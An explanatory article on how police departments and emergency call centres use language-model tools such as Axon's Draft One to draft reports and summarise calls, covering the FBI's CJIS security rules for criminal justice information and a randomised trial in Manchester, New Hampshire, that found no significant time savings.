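# Generative AI in police records and emergency dispatch

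## How police records and emergency dispatch work, and where language models enter

Language models are computer systems, trained on very large amounts of text, that write by predicting how the text they receive is likely to continue. Since 2024 a growing number of police departments have used them to draft incident reports, usually from body camera audio. Some forces also use them for witness statements. Emergency call centres, which answer 911 calls in the United States and 999 or 112 calls in much of Europe, use related software to transcribe, translate and summarise what callers say. Some also let it answer their less urgent lines.

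Police departments and dispatch centers both make records for people who were not there. A police report is generally the only written record of an arrest or a car crash, according to the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*. Fradella and White (2026), two professors who study policing, write in *AI is writing police reports* that nearly all US convictions come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account used to settle a case. An error in the report may therefore never be challenged in cross-examination.

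### One traffic stop, from the call to the court

The following incident is invented, but the records it produces are typical. At 11:40 on a Friday night, a woman calls 911 about a grey pickup that has twice drifted over the centre line in front of her. The call-taker, who is trained to answer and question emergency callers, asks where she is, which way the truck is heading and whether anyone is hurt. The call-taker types the answers into the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system, the software call-takers use to log incidents and dispatchers use to assign units. The entry contains a time, a location, a code for "possible impaired driver", part of a number plate and a line of free text. A separate system stores the recording of the call.

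The dispatcher uses the CAD entry within seconds to choose a patrol car and decide how urgent the call is. Months later, lawyers use its time stamps to check the officer's account of when things happened, and the caller's words may provide the legal basis for the stop. In *Navarette v. California* (2014), the US Supreme Court upheld a stop based on a 911 caller's report that a truck had run her off the road. So it matters whether the entry keeps a caller's phrase, such as "drifted over the line", or replaces it with something stronger.

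The dispatcher radios the description to an officer, here called Pruitt. He finds the truck, pulls it over and reads out the full plate. A query to state and federal databases shows whether anyone has reported the truck stolen and whether the owner has a valid licence or an open warrant. Some of the results are criminal justice information (CJI), data from the FBI's shared systems that agencies must protect under FBI rules. The centre also records the radio channel, which shows to the minute when Pruitt stopped the truck and when he asked for a second car.

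Pruitt's body camera records picture and sound throughout. He smells beer at the window and sees an open can in the cup holder. The driver admits to "two beers, hours ago". He steadies himself on the door as he gets out. Pruitt has him walk nine steps heel to toe along a painted line, turn, and walk back. The driver steps off the line twice, and Pruitt arrests him.

The video is the fullest record of all this, but it is also the slowest to use because it takes forty minutes to watch. Most people who handle the case will start from the report. Pruitt fills in its fields (names, plate, offence codes) and writes a narrative. His sergeant reads the report and either approves it or sends it back. The approved version goes into the records management system, the department's database of reports, and a copy goes to the prosecutor with the video, the breath-test result and the CAD record.

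The prosecutor reads the report to choose charges. A judge may use it to decide whether there was probable cause, the factual basis needed for an arrest, and the defence lawyer studies it before advising on a plea. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, insurers use reports to assign liability, investigators use them when someone accuses an officer of misconduct, and crime statistics draw on them. If the case reaches trial a year later, the jury will usually hear Pruitt in person, but he will have reread his report to remember the night, and the defence will compare his testimony with it line by line.

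### From camera audio to a signed report

A drafting tool is software that turns a recording or notes into a first version of a police report or witness statement. The AI draft is the text it produces before anyone edits it. In officer review, the officer responsible for that draft reads, corrects and signs it. Some products have the officer type facts, others have him answer questions aloud, and the most automated use the body-camera recording. The best documented is Draft One, from Axon, the company that makes Tasers and many of the body cameras American police wear. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026, revised 18 May) describes the procedure in enough detail to walk Pruitt through it.

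**Audio and transcript.** When Pruitt stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically to Axon Evidence, the company's online evidence store. Speech-recognition software, a separate AI system with its own errors, turns the audio into a transcript. Five minutes after the recording ends, he can ask for a draft. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) warns that speech recognition can mishear garbled audio and make things up, and that a language model may compound the mistakes. The draft can use anything the microphone picks up. Murphy and O'Brien (2024), in *Cops are using AI to write reports*, an early account of Draft One in Oklahoma City, described a draft that drew on background sounds and radio chatter.

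**Settings.** Pruitt selects the recordings, the type of incident, the level of charge and a length from about 200 to 800 words. He must also state whether he made an arrest. By default, Draft One blocks reports on arrests and felonies, so Pruitt's department must have lifted the block. The audit log, a record of who used the system, when, and what they did, stores his answers. A supervisor can therefore see whether an officer who was blocked changed "arrest" to "no arrest" and tried again.

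**Extra details.** The software then scans the transcript and suggests points to add, such as the reason for a stop or visual cues (Axon, 2025). Pruitt can type or dictate them, and Axon encourages him to treat this as "an informal memo for your eyes only". The system does not store what he enters, and the log records only that he entered something. If the draft contains a detail that is absent from the transcript, someone checking it later cannot tell from the stored records whether the detail came from Pruitt's memo or the model invented it.

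**Hidden instructions.** The language model receives the transcript along with instructions that the vendor wrote and the officer does not see. In RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports*, funded by the US Justice Department, the data scientist Anthony Berghammer explains that these background prompts can be as simple as telling the model that it is a police expert. Vendors also tune models on policing data, and they treat the details as a trade secret. The underlying models come from larger firms. The Justice Department's community-policing arm reported that Draft One is based on OpenAI's ChatGPT and that a rival, Truleo's Field Notes, runs on Amazon's Bedrock service (COPS Office, 2025).

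Axon advertises in its product sheet, *Draft One*, that "creativity is turned off". The phrase probably refers to a setting, usually called temperature, that controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. Lowering it makes the output more uniform and discourages flourishes, but the most likely sentence can still be false.

The draft is written in the first person, with the officer's name and the date filled in. Where the audio lacks something a report normally contains, the model is supposed to leave a bracketed blank. A sample in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* describes a stop for speeding in a school zone. The first blank reads "[INSERT method of speed determination]", and a later one is for the reason the officer gave a warning instead of a citation. Both blanks are sensible, but the sentences between them deserve as much attention.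 One reads, "The driver acknowledged the infraction and expressed unawareness of the speed limit." This paraphrase leaves out the driver's actual words. He may have admitted the speed, or he may only have said that he did not know the limit, and the difference would matter to a defence lawyer.

**Editing.** Pruitt can now correct, cut and add to the text, with the transcript beside it. Normally he can also play the video there, but Axon's default for a newly created user role allows drafting from transcripts and blocks the footage until an administrator changes the setting. The software rejects a report that still contains an [INSERT] marker, but it can't detect whether an answer is careful, and a report also passes this check if the marker is simply deleted.

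Departments can add two further checks. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft, such as a mention of a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks submission until the officer removes them. Removing them shows that the officer skimmed the draft, but not that they compared it with the recording. The other check requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words around counts as changing them, so an officer can meet the requirement without correcting anything.

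**Signature.** Finally, Pruitt types his name under a statement that he has reviewed the report in detail and believes it to be "an accurate representation of my recollection". Departments can reword this statement. If the department uses another company's records system, he copies the text into that system. In Aurora, Colorado, officers paste the text into a Word document, revise it and then move it into the records system, a police spokesman told the Denver paper Westword. An officer can copy up to half the draft, 250 characters at a time, without signing. The sergeant then reads the edited report. The software keeps the AI draft only if the department has turned on that setting.

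### Things seen but not spoken

Suppose Pruitt worked quietly, as many people do when concentrating. The transcript would include his greeting, the driver's "two beers, hours ago", the instructions for the walking test, some counting and "you're under arrest". It would leave out the smell, the can, the hand on the door and the two steps off the line, which were most of his grounds for the arrest. A draft from this transcript would describe a sobriety test and an arrest but give almost no explanation of how one led to the other, unless Pruitt added the missing details.

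Axon tells users that Draft One "cannot include information that was not spoken aloud" during the incident, apart from what the officer adds. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that a deputy police chief in Anchorage complained about this limit after his department tried the product, because the camera's audio could not capture what officers saw but did not say.

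Axon's main remedy is to have officers talk more. Its guide recommends describing observations and decisions out loud, repeating what people say in noisy places, and translating aloud when someone speaks another language. The May 2026 guide describes Draft One as English-only, while the product sheet, with a 2025 copyright date, advertises mixed English and Spanish, so a department that needs Spanish would have to test it. Narration fills gaps, but it also puts the officer's interpretation into the transcript without distinguishing it from everything else. Boulder's police chief, Stephen Redfearn, told the COPS Office that if an officer says someone appears drunk, the footage will support or undercut it. Footage can show whether the person was swaying, but not whether they smelled of beer.

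Some products analyse video, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and Berghammer describes systems that split footage into images and run object detection on them before the language model writes anything. As of the May 2026 guide, Draft One accepts video files but works from their transcripts, and the product sheet lists "Audio-Only Input" as a feature. *Axon Introduces Three New AI Tools During Opening of Axon Week 2026* (2026) describes another Axon product, Axon Vision, which analyses live camera feeds to spot incidents as they happen. That is a different task from writing up a stop afterwards. Using video to draft reports would also bring difficulties, since the Federation of American Scientists' memo rates turning video into accurate text as even harder than transcribing speech.

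Pruitt's missing steps are an example of omission, where a relevant fact is absent from the output, often because nobody said it aloud. Hallucination is content in a model's output that nothing in its input supports. If the speech recogniser turns "fifteen" into "fifty" and the language model copies it, the report is wrong, but the language model has not hallucinated, because "fifty" was in its input.

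The definition also covers some statements that happen to be true. Reports of a sobriety test followed by an arrest usually say that the driver did badly, so a model is likely to write "he was unable to maintain his balance" whether or not the transcript mentions balance. In Pruitt's case the sentence would be roughly right. He would recognise it, leave it in and sign the report, and the court would receive a statistical guess presented as an officer's observation.

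Language models can also misinterpret officers' commands. If an officer shouts "drop the gun", a model may report the words, or it may report that the suspect was armed. *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025), an article from the City University of New York's journalism school, uses this example to show how an inference could affect a court case.

Officer review is supposed to catch both faults, but automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs, works against it. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who took part in the RTI podcast, says people watch a new tool closely, grow comfortable, and end up following it as drivers follow a navigation app down a road they know to be wrong. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because there is nothing on the page to object to. The bracketed blanks help with the gaps that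 the software is designed to flag.

### Language models in the call centre

Americans place more than 240 million 911 calls a year, according to the Axon Week article. The software that vendors sell to the centres answering them (officially "public safety answering points") does six jobs. A good way to compare these jobs is by who would notice an error.

Live transcription puts the caller's words on the call-taker's screen as the caller speaks. She can glance back for a house number instead of asking again, and a supervisor can follow several calls at once. Because she also hears the caller, she has a fair chance of spotting a wrong word. If Pruitt's caller had spoken only Vietnamese, the usual approach would have been to bring an interpreter onto the line, which takes time. Software can show an English translation almost at once and speak the reply in Vietnamese, but a call-taker who needs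 the translation can't check it for errors as she can a transcript.

Call summaries condense a conversation into a few lines for the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) entry or for the crew on its way. The risks are the same as for police reports, on a smaller scale. A model might shorten "drifted over the line twice" to "drunk driver", and the responding officer would set out expecting one. The call-taker can correct the summary if she has time to read it, but she tends not to have time during the calls that most need summarising.

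Many centres also staff a ten-digit non-emergency number for noise complaints, towed cars and lost property. A voice agent can answer those calls in place of a call-taker, collect the details and create a record. Aurelian is one company that sells such an agent. Some people ring the non-emergency number with an emergency, and the agent must recognise these calls and hand them to a person, because no call-taker is listening who could step in if it fails.

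Sorting tools on the emergency line may group calls about the same motorway crash so that a call about a heart attack does not wait behind them. They may also flag signs of a particular condition. For example, the Danish company Corti built software to detect cardiac arrest during calls. These tools are often classifiers, which assign a label or score but do not write text, so findings about them do not necessarily apply to language models.

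The last job is reviewing recorded calls. Supervisors traditionally listen to a small sample and score each call against a checklist, which covers things like whether the call-taker confirmed the location and gave the right instructions. Software such as GovWorx's CommsCoach can score far more calls. A scoring error comes too late to affect the caller, but it may affect the call-taker's appraisal.

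Axon has also entered this market by buying two suppliers of emergency-call software, Prepared and Carbyne, and combining them as Axon 911. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) presents the product as an extension of its system to the first moment of a call for help. Joining the systems saves retyping, but it also lets errors spread from one record to another. When officers use Draft One inside Axon's own records software, the draft incorporates whatever the report's fields already contain. If a department fills those fields from the CAD entry, a mistaken call summary could end up in the officer's narrative, where a prosecutor might take it for independent confirmation of what the caller said.

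### How many departments use the tools

The safest current statement about Draft One's use is that "hundreds" of US departments have adopted it, as Fradella and White wrote on 1 December 2026. The highest figures in circulation, roughly 600 departments and 600,000 reports, are second-hand. The blogger rawveg gives them in *AI Writes the Police Report* and attributes them to Axon, the company behind the product. Axon (2025) itself gave a firmer but older total of over 100,000 reports in April 2025. Growth from there to 600,000 by late 2026 is plausible.

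Axon's financial results show strong demand but not how many reports the software drafts. In 2025, customers ordered about $750 million of the AI Era Plan, Axon's bundle of AI products. Axon (2026) reported in August that revenue from the bundle had grown by nearly 700% in a year, but a department that buys the bundle may not use every product in it. The annual report's figure of more than 500 agencies refers to Axon Assistant, a voice assistant in the body camera that translates conversations and looks up policy, not to Draft One.

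These numbers are still modest nationally. The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, so even 600 would be about one in thirty, though a few large departments can produce many reports. Roughly three quarters of the agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and hardly any of those employ someone who could evaluate a language model. Vendors tell these small agencies that their products save time, a claim researchers have since tested in controlled trials.

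Competition is also growing. Besides Truleo, the records-software company Mark43 (2026) was promoting its own ReportAI in November, built into the system its customers already use to file reports. According to the Federation of American Scientists' memo, some officers also use free public chatbots on their own initiative. Vendors' counts don't include these officers, and whatever they paste into the chat window leaves the department's control.

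## What the FBI's security rules require when a model handles criminal justice information

Information from the FBI's shared databases remains subject to federal security rules wherever it is sent, including into a language model, so whether an officer may paste text into a chat window depends partly on where the text came from. The FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) sets the minimum rules for every agency, contractor and employee with access to criminal justice information (CJI). CJIS is the FBI division that runs the databases.

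The policy has 20 subject areas, from access control to mobile devices, and none of them is AI. Version 6.0 dates from 27 December 2024, and the FBI released version 6.1 in June 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin 2026-ISRS-001* (2026) describes the approved changes in wording, which concern encryption, deletion, incident reports and training, among other things, but not AI. The Texas Department of Public Safety still presented 6.1 as the newest version in late November 2026.

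The FBI's security controls apply to criminal justice information (CJI) whatever technology handles it (section 2.2). A language model in a drafting tool that receives CJI must therefore meet the same conditions as a database or a fax machine, even though the rules have no chapter on AI.

The FBI will audit against version 5.9.5, an older version of its security rules, until 31 March 2027, according to Knox Systems' *The Complete CJIS Compliance Checklist for Agencies and Vendors* (2026), a vendor's guide. Texas DPS's *CJIS Policy & Documents* names the same version for all audits in Texas. Since October 2024, agencies have faced sanctions for breaching requirements that predate the FBI's recent rewrite, or new ones marked Priority 1. The remaining new requirements become enforceable after 30 September 2027.

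### What counts as CJI

Criminal justice information (CJI) is data that comes from the FBI's CJIS division and that agencies need for their work (section 4.1). The FBI lists five categories: biometric data such as fingerprints, identity histories (a person's record of criminal or civil events), biographic data tied to a case, data on vehicles and other property when it comes with personal information, and histories of criminal incidents. The information remains protected even if someone reads it aloud or retypes it, until someone lawfully releases it to the public or destroys it.

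In the invented traffic stop, Officer Pruitt radios in the driver's name after the arrest. The dispatcher answers that the man has a 2019 conviction for assault and an open warrant in the next county, and Pruitt's body camera records her voice. If the conviction came from the Interstate Identification Index, the national index of criminal records, it is criminal history record information, a type of CJI with tighter limits on use. If the warrant came from the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database of wanted people and stolen property, it is also CJI, but in a less restricted class. In either case, the recording contains CJI. A warrant that existed only in the county's own database would fall outside the federal definition, but nobody could tell from the recording which database it came from.

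Most of Pruitt's narrative is not CJI, because he smelled the beer and saw the missed steps himself. The terms "biographic data" and "case/incident history" refer to data sets that the FBI holds rather than to police reports in general. But if Pruitt adds the assault conviction, that sentence is CJI. A department can't easily protect a single sentence of a report, so it is safer to treat the whole records system as containing CJI.

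The 911 caller's description of a drifting truck did not come from the FBI either, so the recording of her call is not CJI. But the centre also records its radio channel, and the dispatcher's answer about the conviction may be stored on the same server. A CAD entry becomes CJI once someone pastes the result of a federal warrant check into it. The definition exempts control numbers, such as the one that identifies a database record, when no accompanying data reveals CJI or personal information. It does not address a note that reads "checked, no warrants", but a cautious centre would protect that too.

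These cases matter when a department buys software, because a vendor's promise that its transcription tool will never receive CJI depends on what dispatchers say on the radio.

### One radio message through a drafting tool

A department that stores body-camera footage with a cloud company already has to protect the dispatcher's answer in that footage. Using a model to draft a report creates more copies of the answer and may involve another company. The codes in parentheses below are the policy's section labels.

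Pruitt must first log in with more than a password (IA-2), a Priority 1 requirement. Texas DPS tells agencies that multi-factor login is required wherever CJI is accessed. The system must then limit him to the files he is authorized to see (AC-3, AC-6), and if he leaves the department, his access must end within 24 hours (PS-4).

The audio also needs encryption on its way to the cloud because it travels over the internet. The policy lets a dispatcher fax a database result unencrypted over an ordinary telephone line, but it requires encryption if a networked copier sends the same page over the internet. For body-camera uploads, the department needs a federally certified encryption module or a federally validated algorithm (SC-13). According to the California Department of Justice, version 6.1 raised the minimum key length for data in transit from 128 to 256 bits. It also made 256 bits the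 minimum for all stored CJI outside secure premises (SC-28).

Encryption no longer protects the audio and transcript once drafting starts, because the speech-recognition software and the language model need them in readable form. Protection then depends on who else could read them. Anyone with unescorted access to unencrypted CJI, whether police staff or a vendor's engineer, must pass state and national fingerprint checks, and a felony conviction normally disqualifies a person (PS-3).

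In the FBI's worked examples for cloud services, whether a company's staff need fingerprint checks depends on who holds the encryption keys. If an agency rents servers and alone holds the keys, the cloud company's staff need no checks because they cannot read the data. If a software company hosts the agency's records system on another company's cloud, the software company's staff need checks if they can access readable data. The cloud company's staff do not, as long as the software company keeps the keys from them. This last example is hard to reconcile with another control (SC-12), which requires the agency itself to control the keys.

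A model host fits neither example neatly. Suppose a drafting-tool vendor sends Pruitt's transcript to another firm's language model. That firm's computers hold the transcript in readable form while the model runs, no matter who holds the encryption keys to the stored copy. The test is whether any of the firm's staff have the "ability, right, or privilege" to view it. An engineer who can open a stored prompt to investigate a fault has that ability, as does a reviewer who reads flagged prompts to look for misuse. The department needs either fingerprint checks on those people or technical controls that prevent them from viewing the transcript.

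A private company that performs criminal justice work with CJI must also accept the Security Addendum, a standard text that only the FBI can change (SA-9). The Addendum authorises access to criminal histories, limits their use to the purpose for which the agency supplied them, and provides for sanctions. Officers may use an outside system for agency data only after the agency has verified the system's security controls or holds an approved agreement with the organisation hosting it (AC-20(1)). A contract with the drafting-tool vendor alone may not count as such an agreement, because it may not cover the firm that runs the model.

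Vendors often replace their language models, but the policy allows developers to make only those system changes that the agency has approved, and they must document how those changes could affect security and privacy (SA-10). On a plain reading, a vendor needs the department's approval before moving its drafting tool to a new model or host. The requirement is Priority 2, so the FBI can't yet penalise agencies for ignoring it.

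While the model works, copies of the transcript may be held in queues, caches and backups. Cloud storage of CJI must be located in the United States, its territories, tribal lands or Canada, even if the data is encrypted, and must be under the legal authority of a member agency there (SC-28). This storage rule does not settle whether a model abroad may process a prompt without saving it, so a careful department would also specify a processing location in the contract. The host must prevent one customer's data from leaking to another through shared computing resources (SC-4), and the agency must document where its CJI is (CM-12).

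The system must log sign-ins and attempts to open, create, change or delete a file, recording who made each one, when, and with what result (AU-2, AU-3). Staff review these audit logs weekly (AU-6) and normally keep them for at least a year (AU-11). The required fields do not include the prompt, the model version or the AI draft, so the logs could show that Pruitt created a draft at 1:14 a.m. without preserving any of its text. If a developer's error log copies the whole prompt, however, that log becomes another store of CJI that needs protection.

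Vendors may also want to use the data that passes through their systems to improve their products. Metadata derived from readable CJI gets the same protection as CJI, and no cloud provider or associated company may use it for advertising or other commercial purposes (SC-8, SC-28). An agency can approve limited uses, such as spam filtering, diagnostics and usage counts, if the service agreement spells them out. Neither control mentions training language models. Training on the transcript itself seems fairly clearly prohibited, since improving a product for other customers is hard to describe as part of the purpose for which Pruitt's department supplied a criminal history. The rules are harder to apply to by-products, such as a tally of how often officers change a particular phrase, which a vendor could use to improve its software. That use looks commercial, but the vendor might call the tally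 a usage metric.

The conviction may then appear in the AI draft and from there in the report. Officers in Aurora paste drafts into a Word document before entering them in the records system, so that document would be another copy to protect.

Data is harder to delete securely in the cloud. The policy calls for overwriting digital media three times or degaussing them, which means erasing them with a strong magnetic field, before disposal or reuse (MP-6). A department can do that to its own drives but not to a model host's servers. There it has to rely on the contract and, if it controls the encryption keys, on destroying the keys, which the FBI mentions as a method of disposal (SR-12). Agencies may store criminal histories for extended periods only when they are key elements of case or criminal record files (section 4.2.4). A prompt left on a model host's server is very unlikely to qualify,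 although evidence rules may require the department to keep the AI draft.

If someone gets into the stored prompts, staff who discover it must report it inside their organisation within an hour (IR-6). Under version 6.0, the agency had to notify the state's responsible official once it had confirmed the incident. The California Department of Justice explains that version 6.1 removes the wait for confirmation and requires the agency to notify the FBI's information security officer too.

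### Who answers for compliance

The police department is responsible for its CJI even when a vendor holds it. The criminal justice agency keeps management and control of security, including the power to set standards for access and to revoke it (section 3.2.2). A department that hires a contractor must appoint a coordinator who keeps a list of the contractor's employees with access and the dates of their fingerprinting and training (section 3.2.7). Police Chief Magazine's *CJIS Security Policy Modernization* asks whether police leaders know exactly where CJI is stored in their organisations and how it spreads. Drafting tools make CJI harder to track, because one sentence from a dispatcher can end up in the video, the transcript, the prompt, the draft and the report.

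The state's CJIS Systems Agency oversees the department as part of the security programme it runs for everyone in the state who uses the FBI's systems. In Texas this is the Department of Public Safety. The agency's CJIS Systems Officer approves access to the FBI's systems and enforces the policy, and the state cannot outsource that job. States may add stricter rules, so a product that meets one state's rules may need changes to meet another's.

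Emergency call centres often belong to a city or county rather than a police force. Such a centre needs an agreement that leaves the police in control of the criminal justice work (SA-9). If the centre hires a private company to transcribe calls or handle dispatch data, and the work involves criminal justice information, the Security Addendum applies to the company.

According to Mondaq's *FBI Has Updated the Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy*, agencies audit themselves every year and face a formal audit every three years. Outside providers with access to the system also need an audit at least every three years, and the auditing agency can inspect them unannounced (SA-9). One state may share its audit of a contractor's site with another, which can spare a national vendor many repeat audits. Misuse of criminal histories can bring criminal penalties or the loss of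 FBI services, including the federal warrant checks that patrol officers run at the roadside.

The policy creates no FBI certification for drafting tools or other police software, so "CJIS compliant" is the vendor's own claim. Certificates do exist for encryption modules, and contractors sign a certification page that comes with the Addendum. Some vendors cite FedRAMP, the federal government's programme for authorising cloud services. Texas DPS lists expanded guidance on FedRAMP clouds among the changes in version 6.1, but California's list does not. FedRAMP authorisation is useful evidence about a data centre, but it does not include fingerprint checks or a signed Addendum.

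### Public chatbots and government clouds

The FBI lets agencies either write rules for using outside systems, which include the free public chatbots that some officers already use, or ban the use of personally owned and publicly accessible systems for CJI (AC-20). Under both options, the Priority 1 condition described above still applies, so the agency must have verified the host's controls or hold an approved agreement with the host. An officer who opens a free account with a personal email address provides neither the verification nor the agreement, so pasting the dispatcher's answer into that account would breach the policy.

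Deleting the driver's name first may not help, since the definition exempts bare control numbers but has no exemption for anonymised criminal histories.

Pruitt could, however, paste in his own account of the beer, the can and the walking test without breaching the CJIS policy, as long as none of it came from the FBI. He would still be giving details of a named person's arrest to a company that has no contract with his department, which state privacy law or the department's own rules may forbid. A Tallahassee police order, posted online as *Police Department Policy*, covers Axon's report writer, Google Translate and ChatGPT, and its procedures begin with CJIS security. The AI advice on the Texas DPS security news page is instead about criminals who use AI for phishing and for impersonating police chiefs.

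A ban on public chatbots is also hard to enforce, because the department's audit logs cover only its own systems and don't record what an officer types into a personal phone.

The same language model could power a free chatbot and also run in a government cloud. The table compares the protections a department can count on when an officer uses a personal account with those its contract must secure before a cloud-hosted model receives criminal justice information (CJI).

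| Requirement | Free chatbot, personal account | Cloud-hosted model, agency contract |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the host (AC-20(1), SA-9) | None with the department | Approved agreement or verified controls; Security Addendum for contractors doing criminal justice work |
| People who can read prompts (PS-3) | Unknown to the department | Fingerprint checks, or no ability to read CJI |
| Storage location (SC-28) | The company's choice | United States, its territories, tribal lands or Canada |
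| Commercial use of derived data (SC-8, SC-28) | Subject to consumer terms | Forbidden, apart from limited uses the agency approves |
| Audit logs (AU-2, AU-11) | None in the department's hands | Available for review, normally for at least a year |
| Deletion (SI-12, MP-6) | Subject to consumer terms | On the agency's schedule, by an approved method |

A department that buys a drafting tool sold as "government cloud" still has to find out whether the tool sends prompts to a model inside the same protected environment, how long the host keeps them and who can open them. It could avoid an outside host by running a smaller model on its own servers. The FBI's policy does not require encryption for criminal justice information (CJI) stored inside a physically secure location, but anyone who administers those servers and has access to readable CJI, including city IT staff, would still need a fingerprint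 check.

### A secure report can still be false

The policy governs confidentiality and security, and a tool that complies with every control can still write a false report. Suppose the dispatcher had said "no wants", police shorthand for no outstanding warrants, and the speech recogniser had written "known wants". The vendor could encrypt the transcript, keep it in Virginia and fingerprint every engineer, and the AI draft would still wrongly list a warrant for the driver. The error would not normally count as a security incident either, because nobody in this example has exceeded their authority. According to the California Department of Justice, the policy uses "incident" for unauthorised actions or access involving CJI.

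Some of the controls sound relevant to such a mistake but would not necessarily catch it. The integrity control (SI-7) mainly concerns protection against unauthorised changes, and input validation (SI-10) checks that an entry has an acceptable format and range of values. Version 6.0's list of priorities also names a control on the quality of personal information (SI-18), but the body of the policy contains no text for it.

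The FBI has accuracy rules for the shared databases. A police agency's agreement with its state must cover quality assurance, validation of records and "hit confirmation", in which an officer asks the agency that entered a warrant whether the warrant is still active (CA-3). That check would probably expose the false warrant before anyone arrested the driver on it, but it would not catch a draft that misquoted what he said at the window.

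## Controlled trials of report speed and quality

Most of the controlled evidence on whether drafting tools save time or improve reports comes from one 2024 trial of Draft One in Manchester, New Hampshire. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) found no significant difference in report-writing speed between officers with and without the tool.

The result surprised the researchers. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, told RTI International's podcast that he had lectured on the technology for at least two years, fully expecting it to save time. His co-author Matthew Barter is a lieutenant in the Manchester department. The study had no funding, and the team declared no conflicts of interest.

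### How the Manchester trial worked

Manchester has about 115,000 people, and its police department had 249 officers at the time. The researchers randomly assigned 85 patrol officers, 43 to write reports as usual and 42 to use Draft One. They excluded recruits, officers on long leave or in extended training, and anyone who opted out. The two groups were similar in age, sex, race and shift. The AI group had slightly more experience (a median of 4.2 years against 3.5), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

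The officers with the tool watched a 17-minute training video at roll call in May. The instructions were to check each draft thoroughly, to describe what they saw and did aloud while recording, and to open the report in the records management system before asking for a draft. The last instruction mattered because the researchers used that system to time each report, from when an officer opened a new report template until he sent the report for review. They collected 755 reports this way.

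They had also pre-registered the trial, which means they filed their hypothesis and method of analysis before collecting data, so they could not pick a flattering method afterwards. Some officers always write slowly, so the main analysis gave each officer a personal baseline:

minutes per report = control-group average + AI effect + the officer's own pace + everything else

The second term applies only to the AI group, and it is the number the trial was meant to find.

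### A very wide estimate, and some narrower ones

The pre-registered analysis estimated that AI saved 29.7 minutes per report, with a standard error of 39.6 minutes. The 95% confidence interval runs from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes lost. Since the control group averaged 111 minutes per report, the effect could range from eliminating almost all of the writing time to increasing it substantially. This estimate alone could not rule out the vendor's most optimistic claims.

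Past reports had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 47 minutes, so the team calculated that 351 reports per group would be enough to detect a ten-minute saving. In the trial, the spread between reports was 519 minutes because a few had very long durations, presumably because officers opened them and then left them for hours or days. The planning calculation also treated every report as independent, although each officer wrote several. These problems make it hard to accept Adams and colleagues' description of the study as "well-powered" for the main analysis.

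Their supplementary analyses are more useful. The intervals below follow from the standard errors they published.

| Analysis | Reports | Control-group baseline | Estimated AI effect | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registered | 755 | 111 minutes | −29.7 minutes | −107 to +48 minutes |
| Logarithm of duration | 755 | 43 minutes | −2% | −20% to +20% |
| Longest 5% removed | 717 | 47 minutes | +2.9 minutes | −4 to +10 minutes |
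| Under four hours only | 732 | 51 minutes | +2.1 minutes | −6 to +10 minutes |
| Under one hour only | 496 | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 minutes |

The second row is the most trustworthy because taking logarithms reduces the influence of extreme reports without discarding any. The last three rows are less reliable, though they look more precise, because they select reports by writing time, which is the outcome the trial was measuring. If Draft One cut the time for a report from 70 minutes to 50, that report would enter the under-one-hour group and make the officers using AI look slower there.

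The trial rules out a large time saving, but not one of 10% or 15%, which a busy department might still want. The team also compared both groups before and after the tool arrived, using a year of data and 6,084 reports, and again found no significant effect. Adams's summary on the podcast, that the tool "didn't save any time", is slightly stronger than these results support.

### What the clock could have missed

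The time stamps record how long a report was open, not how long anyone worked on it. If an officer opens a report, leaves for a burglary call and returns an hour later, that hour counts. Such interruptions affected both groups, so they probably added more noise than bias.

The trial also timed the whole report, although Draft One writes only the narrative. Adams and colleagues point out that officers must make a separate entry for every person they spoke to and every item they seized. If a report takes 45 minutes and these entries take 30 of them, halving the time for the narrative would save seven or eight minutes, which the trial could easily have missed. Many officers already use templates for routine incidents, so the tool may have replaced a shortcut they had. Manchester's records system comes from another company, CentralSquare, and a department that uses Axon's records software might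 spend less time moving text between systems.

Another explanation, which Barter gave in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops’ Work?*, is that officers probably spent the time they gained verifying and correcting the drafts. If so, the lack of savings is partly good news, because the officers were doing the review that the arrangement depends on. A department could make the same tool look faster by letting its officers check less.

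The measured period excludes some possible savings, such as those from a sergeant returning fewer reports for correction. The officers were also new to the tool, and those who felt comfortable with it after six months might have worked faster. New shift commanders at the start and a police shooting in the final week disrupted the trial, though both groups worked through these events. Adams told KQED's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Changing The Reports Police Write* that the result concerned "one agency, about one outcome at one point in time".

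Manchester decided not to buy. Adams said on the podcast that Axon quoted more than $500,000 for its full software suite, about 23% of what the department had left after payroll. Draft One alone would have taken about 11%.

### Where the 82% came from

Axon's best-known figure for time savings comes from a testimonial. When the company launched Draft One in April 2024, Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024) quoted Robert Younger, a police sergeant in Fort Collins, Colorado, whose department was testing it: "We have seen an 82% decrease in time spent writing reports." Adams told Proof News he suspected that the number was flimsy because it came from officers' own estimates.

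Other figures from Fort Collins are lower. KQED reported that the department's reports took 8 minutes on average with Draft One and 23 without, a reduction of 65%. A year after the launch, Axon put the Fort Collins saving at 67% in *More time for what matters* (2025). In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025), most of them Axon engineers, put the average saving that users claimed at 21.93 minutes per report, or 41.81%. By October 2026 Axon was promising on its website to halve writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026).

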